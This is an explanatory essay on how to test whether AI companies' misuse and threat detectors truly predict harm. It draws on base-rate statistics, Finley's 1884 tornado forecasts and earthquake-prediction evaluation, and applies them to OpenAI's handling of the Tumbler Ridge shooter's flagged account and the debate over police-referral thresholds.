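# Testing whether AI misuse and threat detectors have real foresight: base rates, simple baselines and forward trials

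## Alarms, base rates and skill

Companies that offer AI systems to the public also monitor how people use them, looking for accounts that break their rules, users who may be planning to hurt someone, and forms of abuse that nobody has catalogued yet. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "threat of violence", do some of this work, and human reviewers and investigators do the rest. Outsiders mostly hear about this monitoring through single cases. A detector looks far-sighted when the company reports a user who seems to have been planning an attack, but the company looks negligent when a killer turns out to have had a flagged account.

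A single correct alarm is weak evidence of foresight, because a detector that flags enough people will eventually flag someone who goes on to do harm, even if it can't tell dangerous people from harmless ones. Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the 1880s, psychologists in the 1950s and computer security engineers around 2000. Seismologists, who have had to judge many claimed earthquake predictions, developed some of the strictest tests.

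In all these fields, an *alarm*, or flag, is a detector's output marking a given account, conversation, place or period as dangerous. The *target event* is the outcome the alarm is meant to predict, such as an attack, a confirmed misuse or an earthquake above a set size.

### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT use. Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. When a tool flags an account or conversation, trained staff read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant. The reviewer may dismiss the flag,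 ban the account or pass the case on. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means or a time.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable operation. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's team, which combines policy, enforcement, data science, engineering and threat intelligence. Anthropic also publishes case studies of operations it has stopped. The latest collection, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance, cyber operations and biological misuse.

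According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, between January and June 2026. It made far fewer referrals to law enforcement, a little over 200 in the third quarter of that year. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI released this figure without the number of users or conversations behind it, an earlier quarter for comparison, or a count of the arrests or charges that followed.

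### Three claims behind a flag

The child-safety reports mostly rest on the claim that some content breaks a rule or a law. A reviewer can check that claim immediately, without predicting anything, by comparing the content with the rule. Reviewers still make mistakes, and some cases are borderline.

A company that refers a user over possible violence is claiming that the user will do harm, or at least may well do it. Evidence for or against this claim comes later, if at all, and the company usually doesn't see it. OpenAI has said that referrals help disrupt violent plots, and as support it linked to a news report from Brazil, where police arrested a man accused of discussing plans to kill his young son. According to Rijo, the man left custody after 54 days with an electronic bracelet, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may well have been right, but the arrest alone doesn't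 establish that.

The remaining claim is that *a new kind of risk is emerging*. It concerns a population of users or a technology rather than a particular person. One tool for finding such risks is Anthropic's Clio. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) explains that Clio groups similar conversations, gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups so that human analysts can search them for abuse. An analyst who finds a cluster of conversations about an unfamiliar scam has detected something that already exists. It would take foresight to conclude that the scam will spread or cause serious losses.

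Only claims about what a user will do, or about which threats are emerging, require foresight. Being good at finding broken rules does not make a detector good at predicting either. A classifier could identify every violent fantasy on a platform without error and still be useless for predicting attacks, if the fantasies of people who later attack someone look no different from those of the many more who never do.

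OpenAI's procedure treats the two judgments separately. Reviewers ask whether the activity violates policy "and/or" indicates that the user may carry out an act of violence. News coverage tends to conflate them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the company flagged and banned an account for violating its usage policy and did not refer the user to the police. Canadian police allege that the same person killed eight people in February 2026. The flag correctly identified a policy violation, but the case looks more like a miss as a prediction of violence, because the company never gave the police a warning that later events could have confirmed.

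### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Once the alarm and the target event are clearly defined, every case a detector monitors falls into one of four categories. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center, the US office that forecasts solar storms, classifies its own forecasts the same way.

| | Target event happens | No target event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct negative |

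Four rates follow from these counts, and much of the confusion about detectors comes from taking one of them for another.

The *base rate* is how often the target event occurs in the population and period watched, or hits plus misses, divided by all cases. *Recall* is the share of target events that an alarm covered, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The miss rate is one minus recall. *Precision* is the share of alarms that were right, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the detector flagged, or false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct negatives.

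The phrase "false alarm rate" has two meanings in the literature. Computer scientists normally use it for the false positive rate, which is false alarms divided by all cases where there was no real threat. In seismology, *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) defines it as false alarms divided by all alarms, which is one minus precision. Meteorologists have used it both ways. *False alarms and close calls*, an article on tornado warnings in the United States, gave the national "false alarm rate" for 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three warnings in four had no tornado behind them. Its 2009 *Corrigendum*, titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", addressed the terminology. A false alarm rate of 1% can therefore describe a detector whose flags are nearly all correct or, if real threats are rare enough, one whose flags are nearly all wrong.

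### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A developer can measure recall and the false positive rate in a laboratory by running the detector on examples whose true status is known. Precision depends on something further, the base rate in the place where the detector will actually run. The relation between them takes three lines. Suppose the detector watches *N* users, of whom a fraction *b* are dangerous. Let *r* stand for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

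hits = *N* × *b* × *r*

false alarms = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The number of users cancels out. The last line is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given danger into the probability of danger given an alarm. When danger is rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so precision depends on the ratio of *b* × *r* to *f*. If the false positive rate is much larger than the base rate, most alarms are false, no matter how high the recall is.

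Suppose a company has a billion users, one in a million of them is dangerous, and its detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 990 of the 1,000 dangerous users. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000, or about a million people. Of the roughly 1,001,000 flags, 990 are correct, so precision is about 0.1%, or one in 1,011.

On a laboratory test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless users, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9% by Bayes' rule. Its precision differs in real use only because the mix of users differs. A classifier's published recall and false positive rate alone therefore do not determine how many of its flags in real use are correct.

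Better recall would hardly help, because even perfect recall would add only ten correct flags to the 990. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate about a thousandfold, to roughly one harmless user in a million.

People often judge an alarm by the detector's recall and ignore how rare the event is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. The classic warning in psychology came from Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. Clinical psychologists used test scores and patterns of answers to classify patients and predict their outcomes. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that nobody could check this for most published tests, because base rates were "virtually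 never reported". They had also noticed that colleagues confused the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. A later experiment, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, found that people made the same mistake even when they supplied the base rates themselves and were trying to be accurate.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the base-rate argument to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network with a few dozen users whose machines write a million log records a day. Two break-ins happen daily, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of one in 100,000, precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) is about 67%. With a more realistic recall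 of 70%, it is still 58%. But at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even if the detector misses nothing. Over that range, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on recall.

Axelsson worried about the person who has to answer the alarms. The network has one security officer, who also has other duties. No experiments on security staff existed, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded from these that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. An officer who no longer trusts the detector ignores its genuine alarms too, so its recall on paper doesn't protect anyone.

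### What low precision leaves open

The detector in the invented example has some value. Before it runs, each user has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Among those it flags, the chance is one in 1,011, which is 989 times the average. Flagging a million users at random would catch about one dangerous person. The detector leaves only ten dangerous people among the 999 million users it doesn't flag, so an unflagged user is about 100 times less likely than average to be dangerous.

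The ratio of precision to base rate always equals recall divided by the share of all users flagged. Here, 99% divided by about 0.1% gives the figure of 989. The ratio is high when a detector catches a large share of the target events while flagging a small share of users.

A flag that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 can justify a closer look but not a call to the police, which is why human reviewers are put behind the classifier. Suppose, again for illustration, that reviewers recognize 90% of the dangerous users among the flags and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless ones. They would send up 891 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, raising precision from 0.1% to about 8%. Recall would fall to 89%, because the reviewers would miss some of the dangerous users the classifier had caught. The 1% error rate is also generous, because the harmless users who reach a reviewer have conversations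 that already looked dangerous to a classifier, so they will be harder to clear than users drawn at random.

None of these calculations is possible for OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals. Precision would require knowing how many of the people referred were on the way to violence. Recall would also require a count of violent users the company never referred, and the base rate would require that count and the size of the population watched.

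### Finley's tornadoes

Rare events can also make a forecaster look much better than he is. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. For each district he stated whether conditions over the following hours, usually eight, would favor tornadoes. He published the results in July, and most of his percentages of correct forecasts were above 95.

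Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools Finley's results into a single table. Out of 2,803 forecasts there were 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. Finley was therefore right 96.6% of the time, but nearly all of his correct forecasts were for quiet days that anyone could have predicted. Two months after Finley's article, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2% of the time, without studying the weather. Gilbert wrote that the fallacy was to assume that correctly predicting a tornado is as hard as predicting its absence.

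By the measure Finley chose, he did worse than he would have by always forecasting no tornado. But his alarms were informative, because 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts were hits. Gilbert calculated that 100 forecasts placed at random would have had about two (100 × 51 / 2,803).

In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score that gives credit for this. He imagined that an infallible forecaster, who raises an alarm for every tornado and never otherwise, makes some fraction *i* of the forecasts, and that a guesser, who raises alarms at random with frequency *g*, makes the rest. Recall for the pair is therefore *i* + (1 − *i*) × *g*, and the false positive rate is (1 − *i*) × *g*. The difference is *i*, so Peirce's score is recall minus the false positive rate. Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His record matches that of a forecaster who knows the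 answer slightly more than half the time and guesses otherwise. A forecaster who always or never raises an alarm scores zero.

| | Invented misuse detector | Finley, 1884 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.0001% | 1.8% |
| Recall | 99% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Precision | 0.1% | 28% |
| Precision divided by base rate | 989 | 15 |
| Share of all cases judged correctly | 99.9% | 96.6% |
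| The same share if no alarm is ever raised | 99.9999% | 98.2% |
| Peirce's score | 0.989 | 0.523 |

Finley's "false alarm rate" is 72% in the seismologists' sense and 2.6% in the computer scientists'. The 72% is less damning than it sounds. *False alarms and close calls* gives a figure of 76% for American tornado warnings in 2003, after more than a century of progress in meteorology, and the National Weather Service aimed to reduce it only to 70% by 2010. Some of Finley's false alarms may also have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported, since, as he noted, his roughly 800 reporting stations could not cover the territory.

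The table also shows a problem with Meehl and Rosen's standard, which requires a detector to make more correct decisions than the base rates alone would give. Taken literally, it rejects both detectors, because never issuing a warning is right more often than either of them. Almost any detector of very rare events will fail this standard, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. People who want tornado warnings evidently don't weigh the two equally. The authorities of the 1880s took the harm an alarm could do very seriously. While Finley was still developing his methods, the Army Signal Service banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts, partly because of gaps in its observing network and partly, according to NOAA, for fear of mass panic.

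Peirce's score has the opposite weakness. When events are rare, it comes close to recall alone, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center. The invented misuse detector gets 0.989 while flagging a million harmless people. If its false positive rate rose tenfold, it would flag ten million, and the score would fall only to 0.98. Among the scores devised by Finley's other critics, Gilbert's gave him 0.216 and M. H. Doolittle's gave him 0.142, so the same four counts can score from 0.14 to 0.97, depending on the formula. Doolittle thought it was pointless to average such different kinds of forecast, and wrote that Finley had usefully illustrated "the worthlessness of such computations".

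In 1889 H. H. Clayton raised a further objection that applies directly to AI detectors. Clayton argued that everyone ought to know the climate of the place where they live, so a forecast has value only to the extent that it beats a statement of "well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts". In present-day terms, Clayton was asking for a *reference rule*, a simple forecast that uses only known, easily obtained facts. *Skill* is how much better a forecaster does than that rule on the same events. Finley's positive Peirce score shows skill against the crudest reference rule, which is never to forecast a tornado. We cannot tell from four totals whether he would have beaten a rule based on which districts and months have the most tornadoes. The same doubt applies to the factor of 989 in the invented example, because it compares flagged users with the average user and not with those whom a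 simple rule would have picked out.

### Why earthquakes are a good school

Seismologists have also used Peirce's formula, which they called an "R-score". Luen and Stark describe an evaluation of official Chinese earthquake predictions for 1990 to 1998 that divided the study region into 3,743 cells. The R-score was the share of cells with earthquakes that the predictions covered, minus the share of cells without earthquakes that had false alarms.

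Earthquake prediction has the features that make misuse and threat detection hard to judge. Large earthquakes are rare, so a method can go years without a fair test, and Luen and Stark note that there are too few data to decide between competing statistical models of when they occur. The damage is costly, which puts pressure on forecasters to raise an alarm, but false alarms are expensive too. There is also a long record of claimed successes to learn from. People have based predictions on animal behavior, water levels in wells, radio waves, cloud formations and changes in the pattern of small tremors. Luen and Stark point out that almost any of these methods will sometimes succeed by chance. When they wrote, prominent geophysicists still disagreed about whether earthquakes can be predicted even in principle.

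Earthquakes also cluster in space and time. Most occur on existing faults, the largest mainly in a narrow band around the Pacific, and a large one almost always has aftershocks. Someone with no insight can therefore do better than chance by simply predicting another earthquake wherever one has just happened.

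## Deciding in advance what counts as a correct warning

Suppose a forecaster announces in February that northern California will have a strong earthquake in the spring. In early June, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake strikes just off the coast. The forecaster says the prediction was correct, since the shaking cracked some walls, the seabed there is arguably part of the region, and spring lasts until about June 20. A critic disagrees, taking "strong" to mean at least magnitude 6 and spring to end in May. They cannot settle the argument because the forecaster did not define "strong," "northern California" or "spring" in advance.

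A success rate is meaningless unless someone has specified, before anyone knows the outcome, the target event, the time window, the population or area watched, and the *source of truth*, which is the record used to decide whether the event happened.

### What an earthquake prediction has to state

A testable version of the forecast might be that at least one earthquake of moment magnitude 6.0 or more, less than 40 kilometers deep, will occur between March 1 and May 31 with its epicenter inside a polygon defined by the listed corners. The US Geological Survey's catalogue, as it stands on December 1, would determine whether the forecast was correct.

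Naming the earthquake catalogue in advance matters because a forecaster who chooses it afterwards can sometimes pick one that makes the forecast count as correct. Seismologists use several magnitude scales, of which moment magnitude is one. Agencies often differ by a few tenths of a unit on the same earthquake, and they revise their figures as more data come in.

Small concessions also add up quickly. Suppose the polygon has one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more every ten years on average, at random times. The chance of at least one in a given three months is 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5%. Now suppose a lenient judge accepts a magnitude of 5.7. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit drop in magnitude, so lowering the threshold by 0.3 doubles the number that qualify. The judge also accepts earthquakes up to three months late, which doubles the number again, and earthquakes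 in an equally active area next door, which doubles it once more. The expected number of qualifying earthquakes has risen from 0.025 to 0.2, and a forecaster with no insight now succeeds 18% of the time instead of 2.5%. Seismologists' long dispute over a series of Greek predictions was partly about such allowances.

A forecast with firm limits can be clearly shown to be wrong. In the 1980s the US Geological Survey forecast, with about 95% confidence, that an earthquake of around magnitude 6 would strike near Parkfield, California, before 1993. The forecast was right about the place and size but wrong about the date, because the earthquake struck in September 2004.

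### The equivalent for a dangerous-user flag

An AI company could specify a test of its police referrals in the same way. The values below are invented, and other choices would be reasonable.

| What to fix | Earthquake prediction | Dangerous-user flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | The forecast, published before March 1 | A referral to the police during June 2027 |
| Target event | Magnitude 6.0 or more, less than 40 km deep | The user deliberately kills or seriously injures someone |
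| Population or area | Epicenters inside the listed polygon | Everyone in Canada who used the service in June 2027, with all of one person's accounts counted together |
| Window | March 1 to May 31 | July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2028 |
| Source of truth | The US Geological Survey's catalogue on December 1 | Police and court records, searched at the end of 2029 for flagged and unflagged users alike |

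The last row is by far the hardest to fill. Seismometers record every large earthquake, predicted or not, but nobody keeps a list of violent acts matched to the perpetrators' chatbot accounts. The company would also have to decide beforehand whether a foiled plot counts as a target event. Otherwise, it could count every arrest as a hit and ignore every release without charge.

OpenAI's criterion for going to the police, "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", includes a time window and a probability but puts no number on either. "Imminent" could mean tonight or this year, and "credible" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Reviewers may need that flexibility, but an outsider can't score their decisions without knowing what time window and probability they applied.

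The wording has also varied. The journalist Noor Al-Sibai quotes OpenAI's August 2025 rule, which concerned "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In February 2026 the company described its earlier threshold as "credible and imminent planning". These may all describe one internal standard. But finding evidence of planning in a conversation is different from judging future risk, and anyone scoring past decisions would need to know which test the reviewers were applying at the time.

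### How labels go wrong

A *label* is the recorded verdict on a case, such as "dangerous" or "harmless". Evaluators score the detector against these labels, so if the labels are wrong, every rate calculated from them is wrong too.

A label is *circular* if the detector being tested influenced it. Suppose a classifier flags a conversation as high-risk for violence. A reviewer who sees the flag will probably read an ambiguous passage as more threatening than they would have otherwise. If the company then reports the share of flags that reviewers upheld as the classifier's precision, it is partly measuring how much reviewers trust the classifier. The usual remedy is to mix flagged and unflagged conversations and have reviewers judge them all without seeing the flags.

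Police records can be circular in the same way. Officers who visit a user after a referral may find an illegal weapon that they would not otherwise have looked for. The referred user then seems more dangerous than an identical user whom nobody reported.

A second problem arises when a company checks only the cases it flagged. In medicine, where doctors tend to order a biopsy for patients with a positive test and not for the others, researchers call this *verification bias*. It leaves precision alone but can inflate recall enormously. Take a platform with a million users, of whom 200 are dangerous. Its detector flags 1,000 people, including 80 of the 200. Reviewers examine all 1,000 and, let us suppose, judge every one correctly. Nobody examines the other 999,000, but five of the 120 dangerous people among them come to light anyway, through news reports or complaints. Then

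true recall = 80 / 200 = 40%

apparent recall = 80 / (80 + 5) = 94%

If none of the 120 misses had come to light, apparent recall would have been 100%. Apparent recall also falls little when the detector gets worse. Suppose the company raises the threshold so that the detector catches only 40 of the 200, and misses come to light at the same rate as before. True recall halves to 20%, but apparent recall falls only from 94% to 86%.

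The company could check a random sample of unflagged users, but dangerous people are so rare that a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one. Sampling heavily just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged users with the highest scores include 90 of the 120 dangerous people the detector missed. By reviewing one in five of these users, the company would find about 18 and correctly estimate 90. The other 30 are scattered among 979,000 people, and a further sample of 10,000 from this group would most likely turn up none. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding none is compatible with a rate of up to about three in 10,000, or some 290 more dangerous people. Ignoring chance variation in the 18, the company could then say only that its recall is between 17% and 47%, which is still enough to rule out 94%.

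Companies can also use policy violations as a proxy for later harm. Bans are plentiful and quick to count, so they make convenient labels, but a classifier trained and tested on bans will learn to predict bans rather than attacks.

Harm may come long after the flag. An evaluator who stops tracking outcomes after 90 days will count a correct warning as a false alarm if the attack comes in the eighth month. The harm may also never be connected with the account, for example because the attacker used another name or another company's chatbot. The harms that are traced are mostly notorious, because companies search their records for a mass killer whose name is in the news, but nothing prompts them to search after an ordinary assault. The known misses are therefore a small, unrepresentative sample of all misses.

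### The Tumbler Ridge case

Several of these problems meet in the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was then 17. According to one family's lawsuit, quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". Mother Jones (2026) reports that the user had been describing scenarios involving gun violence, and that a group of staff debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI banned the account and told no one outside the company.

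Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. US prosecutors allege that from November 2025 she discussed preparations for an attack in private messages with a man in Washington state. They have charged him with conspiracy. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

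OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the second account only after the police released her name. The company then gave the account to investigators. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in June. She added that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today, under its "enhanced" referral protocol. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

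The people suing OpenAI give a different account of part of this. Bond reports that they allege the company's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat against real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that its public relations side overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has called it "absolutely false" that the executive they name took part in the original decision. He also denies that political or public relations considerations affect such decisions.

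### A hit or a miss

Whether OpenAI foresaw the attack depends on how one defines the alarm and the target event. All the verdicts below fit the same facts.

| Alarm | Target event | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The automated flag of June 2025 | A breach of the rules on violence | Hit |
| The automated flag of June 2025 | The user kills someone within 12 months | Hit |
| The automated flag of June 2025 | The user kills someone within six months | False alarm |
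| A referral to the police | The user kills someone within 12 months | Miss |
| A referral to the police | The user kills someone within 30 days | Correct negative |

The first verdict is the most secure, although OpenAI's own reviewers supplied the label. The last is the most favorable reading of the decision not to call the police. If "imminent" means within a month, the reviewers were right that no attack was imminent. But that correct judgment helped nobody, which is a reason to doubt that a month is the window the public cares about.

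The result also depends on whether an evaluator counts accounts or people. If the evaluator counts accounts, no harm came from the flagged account after June, because OpenAI had closed it, and the company missed the second account entirely, as far as anyone has reported. If the evaluator counts people, OpenAI flagged the right person eight months ahead and then lost track of her.

If the plaintiffs are right about the investigators' recommendation, the table is also missing an alarm. That alarm would count as a hit within 12 months for the investigators, and the failure would belong to whoever overruled them. A proper test would avoid this uncertainty by separately logging the verdicts of the classifier, the reviewers and the executives as each is made.

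None of these verdicts shows that a referral would have stopped the attack. British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). But the police had already answered several mental-health calls at the household, and had at one point seized firearms and later returned them to their owner.

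### Changing the threshold afterwards

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account may well be true, but it is very weak evidence that the company has become better at recognizing future attackers. Anyone can write a rule that catches a case they already know about. Both "refer every account that we ban for violence" and "refer everyone who mentions a gun" would have caught this one.

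To tell whether a new referral rule is better or merely looser, we need to know how many other people it flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts for violent content in the year to June 2025 and referred 100 of them to the police. Under the new protocol, reviewers might have referred 300 of those accounts, or 8,000. They would have added 200 people in the first case and 7,900 in the second, including the same known killer in both. O'Leary's sentence would be true either way. Neither her letter nor the quarterly referral total that OpenAI released later gives the number of additional accounts.

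The timing of the change gives OpenAI a partial defense. Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental-health, behavioral and law-enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, and that it had also made them more flexible. If the new criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI did not tailor them to Van Rootselaar. But the people who decided that her account meets the new criteria knew what she had done. An earlier date would also raise the awkward question of whether anyone went back over accounts the company had already banned, a review the letter doesn't mention.

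OpenAI could measure how much wider the new rule is without waiting for another attack. It could take every account it banned for violence in the first half of 2025, remove the names, and have reviewers apply the old and new criteria to each. Reviewers would probably recognize Van Rootselaar's conversations from the press, but this would hardly affect how many of the other accounts they would refer. To learn whether the people behind those accounts are dangerous, the company would have to trace what they did afterwards, which raises the labeling difficulties described above. A cleaner test would freeze the new criteria and then score them on people whose outcomes are not yet known.

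O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. That is sensible, but if the company adjusts a threshold after every notorious case, its rules will always fit past cases, and their recall on those cases won't show whether they would catch the next attack.

### The argument over the threshold

OpenAI has given several reasons for its high threshold for reporting users to the police. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the company warns that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns. In a letter, O'Leary stresses the privacy of the vast majority of the service's hundreds of millions of users. The company also worries that police may turn up at the homes of people who have broken no law. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article that favors mandatory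 reporting, concedes that such visits can escalate and cause serious harm, and that expert screening can reduce this danger but not remove it. People were also furious that OpenAI would report users to the police at all, Al-Sibai reported when the company published its referral rule in August 2025.

Critics object mainly to AI companies setting their own threshold for reporting. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante points out that banks must by law report transactions linked to money laundering, and that health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients, while AI companies decide for themselves. She argues that companies will lean towards doing nothing if they face no penalty for a wrong threshold. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national minimum standard. CP24 reported that he called OpenAI's assurance about its new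 rules "cold comfort" for the families. Edelson, the plaintiffs' law firm, asks in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* whether the company's policies allowed for the risk of not reporting, or only for the risk of reporting too much.

Edelson's question can be made precise by asking how bad it is to miss an attacker compared with sending the police to a harmless person. If a company judges that missing an attacker is 1,000 times as bad, it should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about one in 1,000. If it judges the ratio to be ten, the cutoff is about one in 11. "Credible" could describe either policy. OpenAI hasn't published a ratio, and neither Eby nor Giansante proposes one.

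The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against lower thresholds for reporting to the police. He thinks reporting the account would have been better in hindsight, but that people should judge the company by its process and whether it followed that process. He has a point, since even a sound rule for rare events will sometimes miss one, so a single terrible outcome can't show that the rule was unsound. But outsiders can't judge a process from one failure, either. Geist asks for published escalation standards and annual totals of disclosures to the police. Those totals would show how many alarms there were, but not how many were correct.

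Even with a legal duty to report, someone would have to decide what counts as a correct warning. *Closing the Reporting Gap* acknowledges that such a law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where a credible threat of imminent harm "is not necessarily clear". Lawmakers would still have to choose a target event and a time window, and somebody would have to check the cases that companies did not report.

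### The courts and the inquest

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 more complaints followed on September 2. British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

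On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on December 8, with narrow redactions, and held back the conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out a proposal for sealing them. Readers will be able to judge for themselves how alarming the conversations were, but they will already know that the user became a shooter, and they won't see the conversations of users who wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

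British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest in March. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* describes a public hearing where a jury of five to seven people will examine AI's role, how the shooter got her weapons, and mental-health care in remote areas. The jury can recommend changes, and the coroner doesn't have to wait for the police investigation to finish. By early December there was no news of a hearing date.

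## The simple rule a detector must beat

Once a company has fixed its target event and counted its hits, it needs a baseline to compare them with. The usual baseline is the number of hits expected from random guessing, but that is often very easy to beat. Suppose a town has rain on one day in five, mostly in long spells, so that 60% of wet days are followed by another wet day. Forecasting rain whenever it rained the day before will be right 60% of the time, three times as often as forecasting it on random days, and requires only knowing the previous day's weather. Luen and Stark argue that a meteorologist who can't beat this rule is of little use, and that the same is true of an earthquake forecaster who can't beat a similarly simple rule.

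### A trivial rule that passes a standard test

Luen and Stark made up a rule that needs no insight to show how easy it is to beat chance. Whenever an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more strikes anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another at least as large within 50 kilometers and 21 days.

They applied the rule to a global catalogue for 2000 to 2004, which lists 2,013 earthquakes of that size, so the rule raised 2,013 alarms. Of these earthquakes, 320 struck within 50 kilometers and 21 days of an earlier one on the list. Most of the 320 were smaller shocks that followed a larger one, and predicting those shows little skill. Luen and Stark therefore counted an earthquake as a hit only if no larger one had struck within 50 kilometers in the previous 21 days. That left 85 hits, or about 4% of all the earthquakes.

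To judge whether 85 is a lot, statisticians use a *null hypothesis*, which describes how events would fall if the forecaster had no ability. They calculate how often luck alone would do at least as well under that hypothesis. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, they usually call the result statistically significant.

Luen and Stark chose a null hypothesis that seismologists often use. A computer keeps the place and magnitude of every earthquake in the catalogue but shuffles their dates. It leaves the alarms unchanged and counts how many of the shuffled earthquakes fall inside one. In 1,000 shuffles, the highest count was 48, well below the rule's 85, so the rule passed the test. It also passed when Luen and Stark used a single year or a higher magnitude threshold.

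| Period | Smallest magnitude | Earthquakes | Hits | Most hits in 1,000 shuffles | Estimated probability of doing as well by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 5.5 | 445 | 30 | 28 | Under 0.1% |
| 2004 | 5.8 | 207 | 7 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 2000–2004 | 5.5 | 2,013 | 85 | 48 | Under 0.1% |
| 2000–2004 | 5.8 | 996 | 29 | 19 | Under 0.1% |

The rule would have looked even better against a cruder null hypothesis, that earthquakes strike evenly across the globe and over time. Each alarm covers about one part in 65,000 of the Earth's surface for 21 days out of five years, so all 2,013 together cover at most 0.036% of the space and time available. Under that hypothesis, we would expect fewer than one earthquake to fall inside an alarm. Shuffling the dates is a stricter test because it at least keeps the earthquakes on their faults.

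### Why the shuffled catalogues mislead

The test shows that real earthquakes do not come at random times, which seismologists already knew. It doesn't show that the rule has any foresight. Shuffling breaks up the clusters, so a small shock and the larger one that followed it three days later may end up two years apart. A rule that depends entirely on clustering will therefore score fewer hits in the shuffled catalogue.

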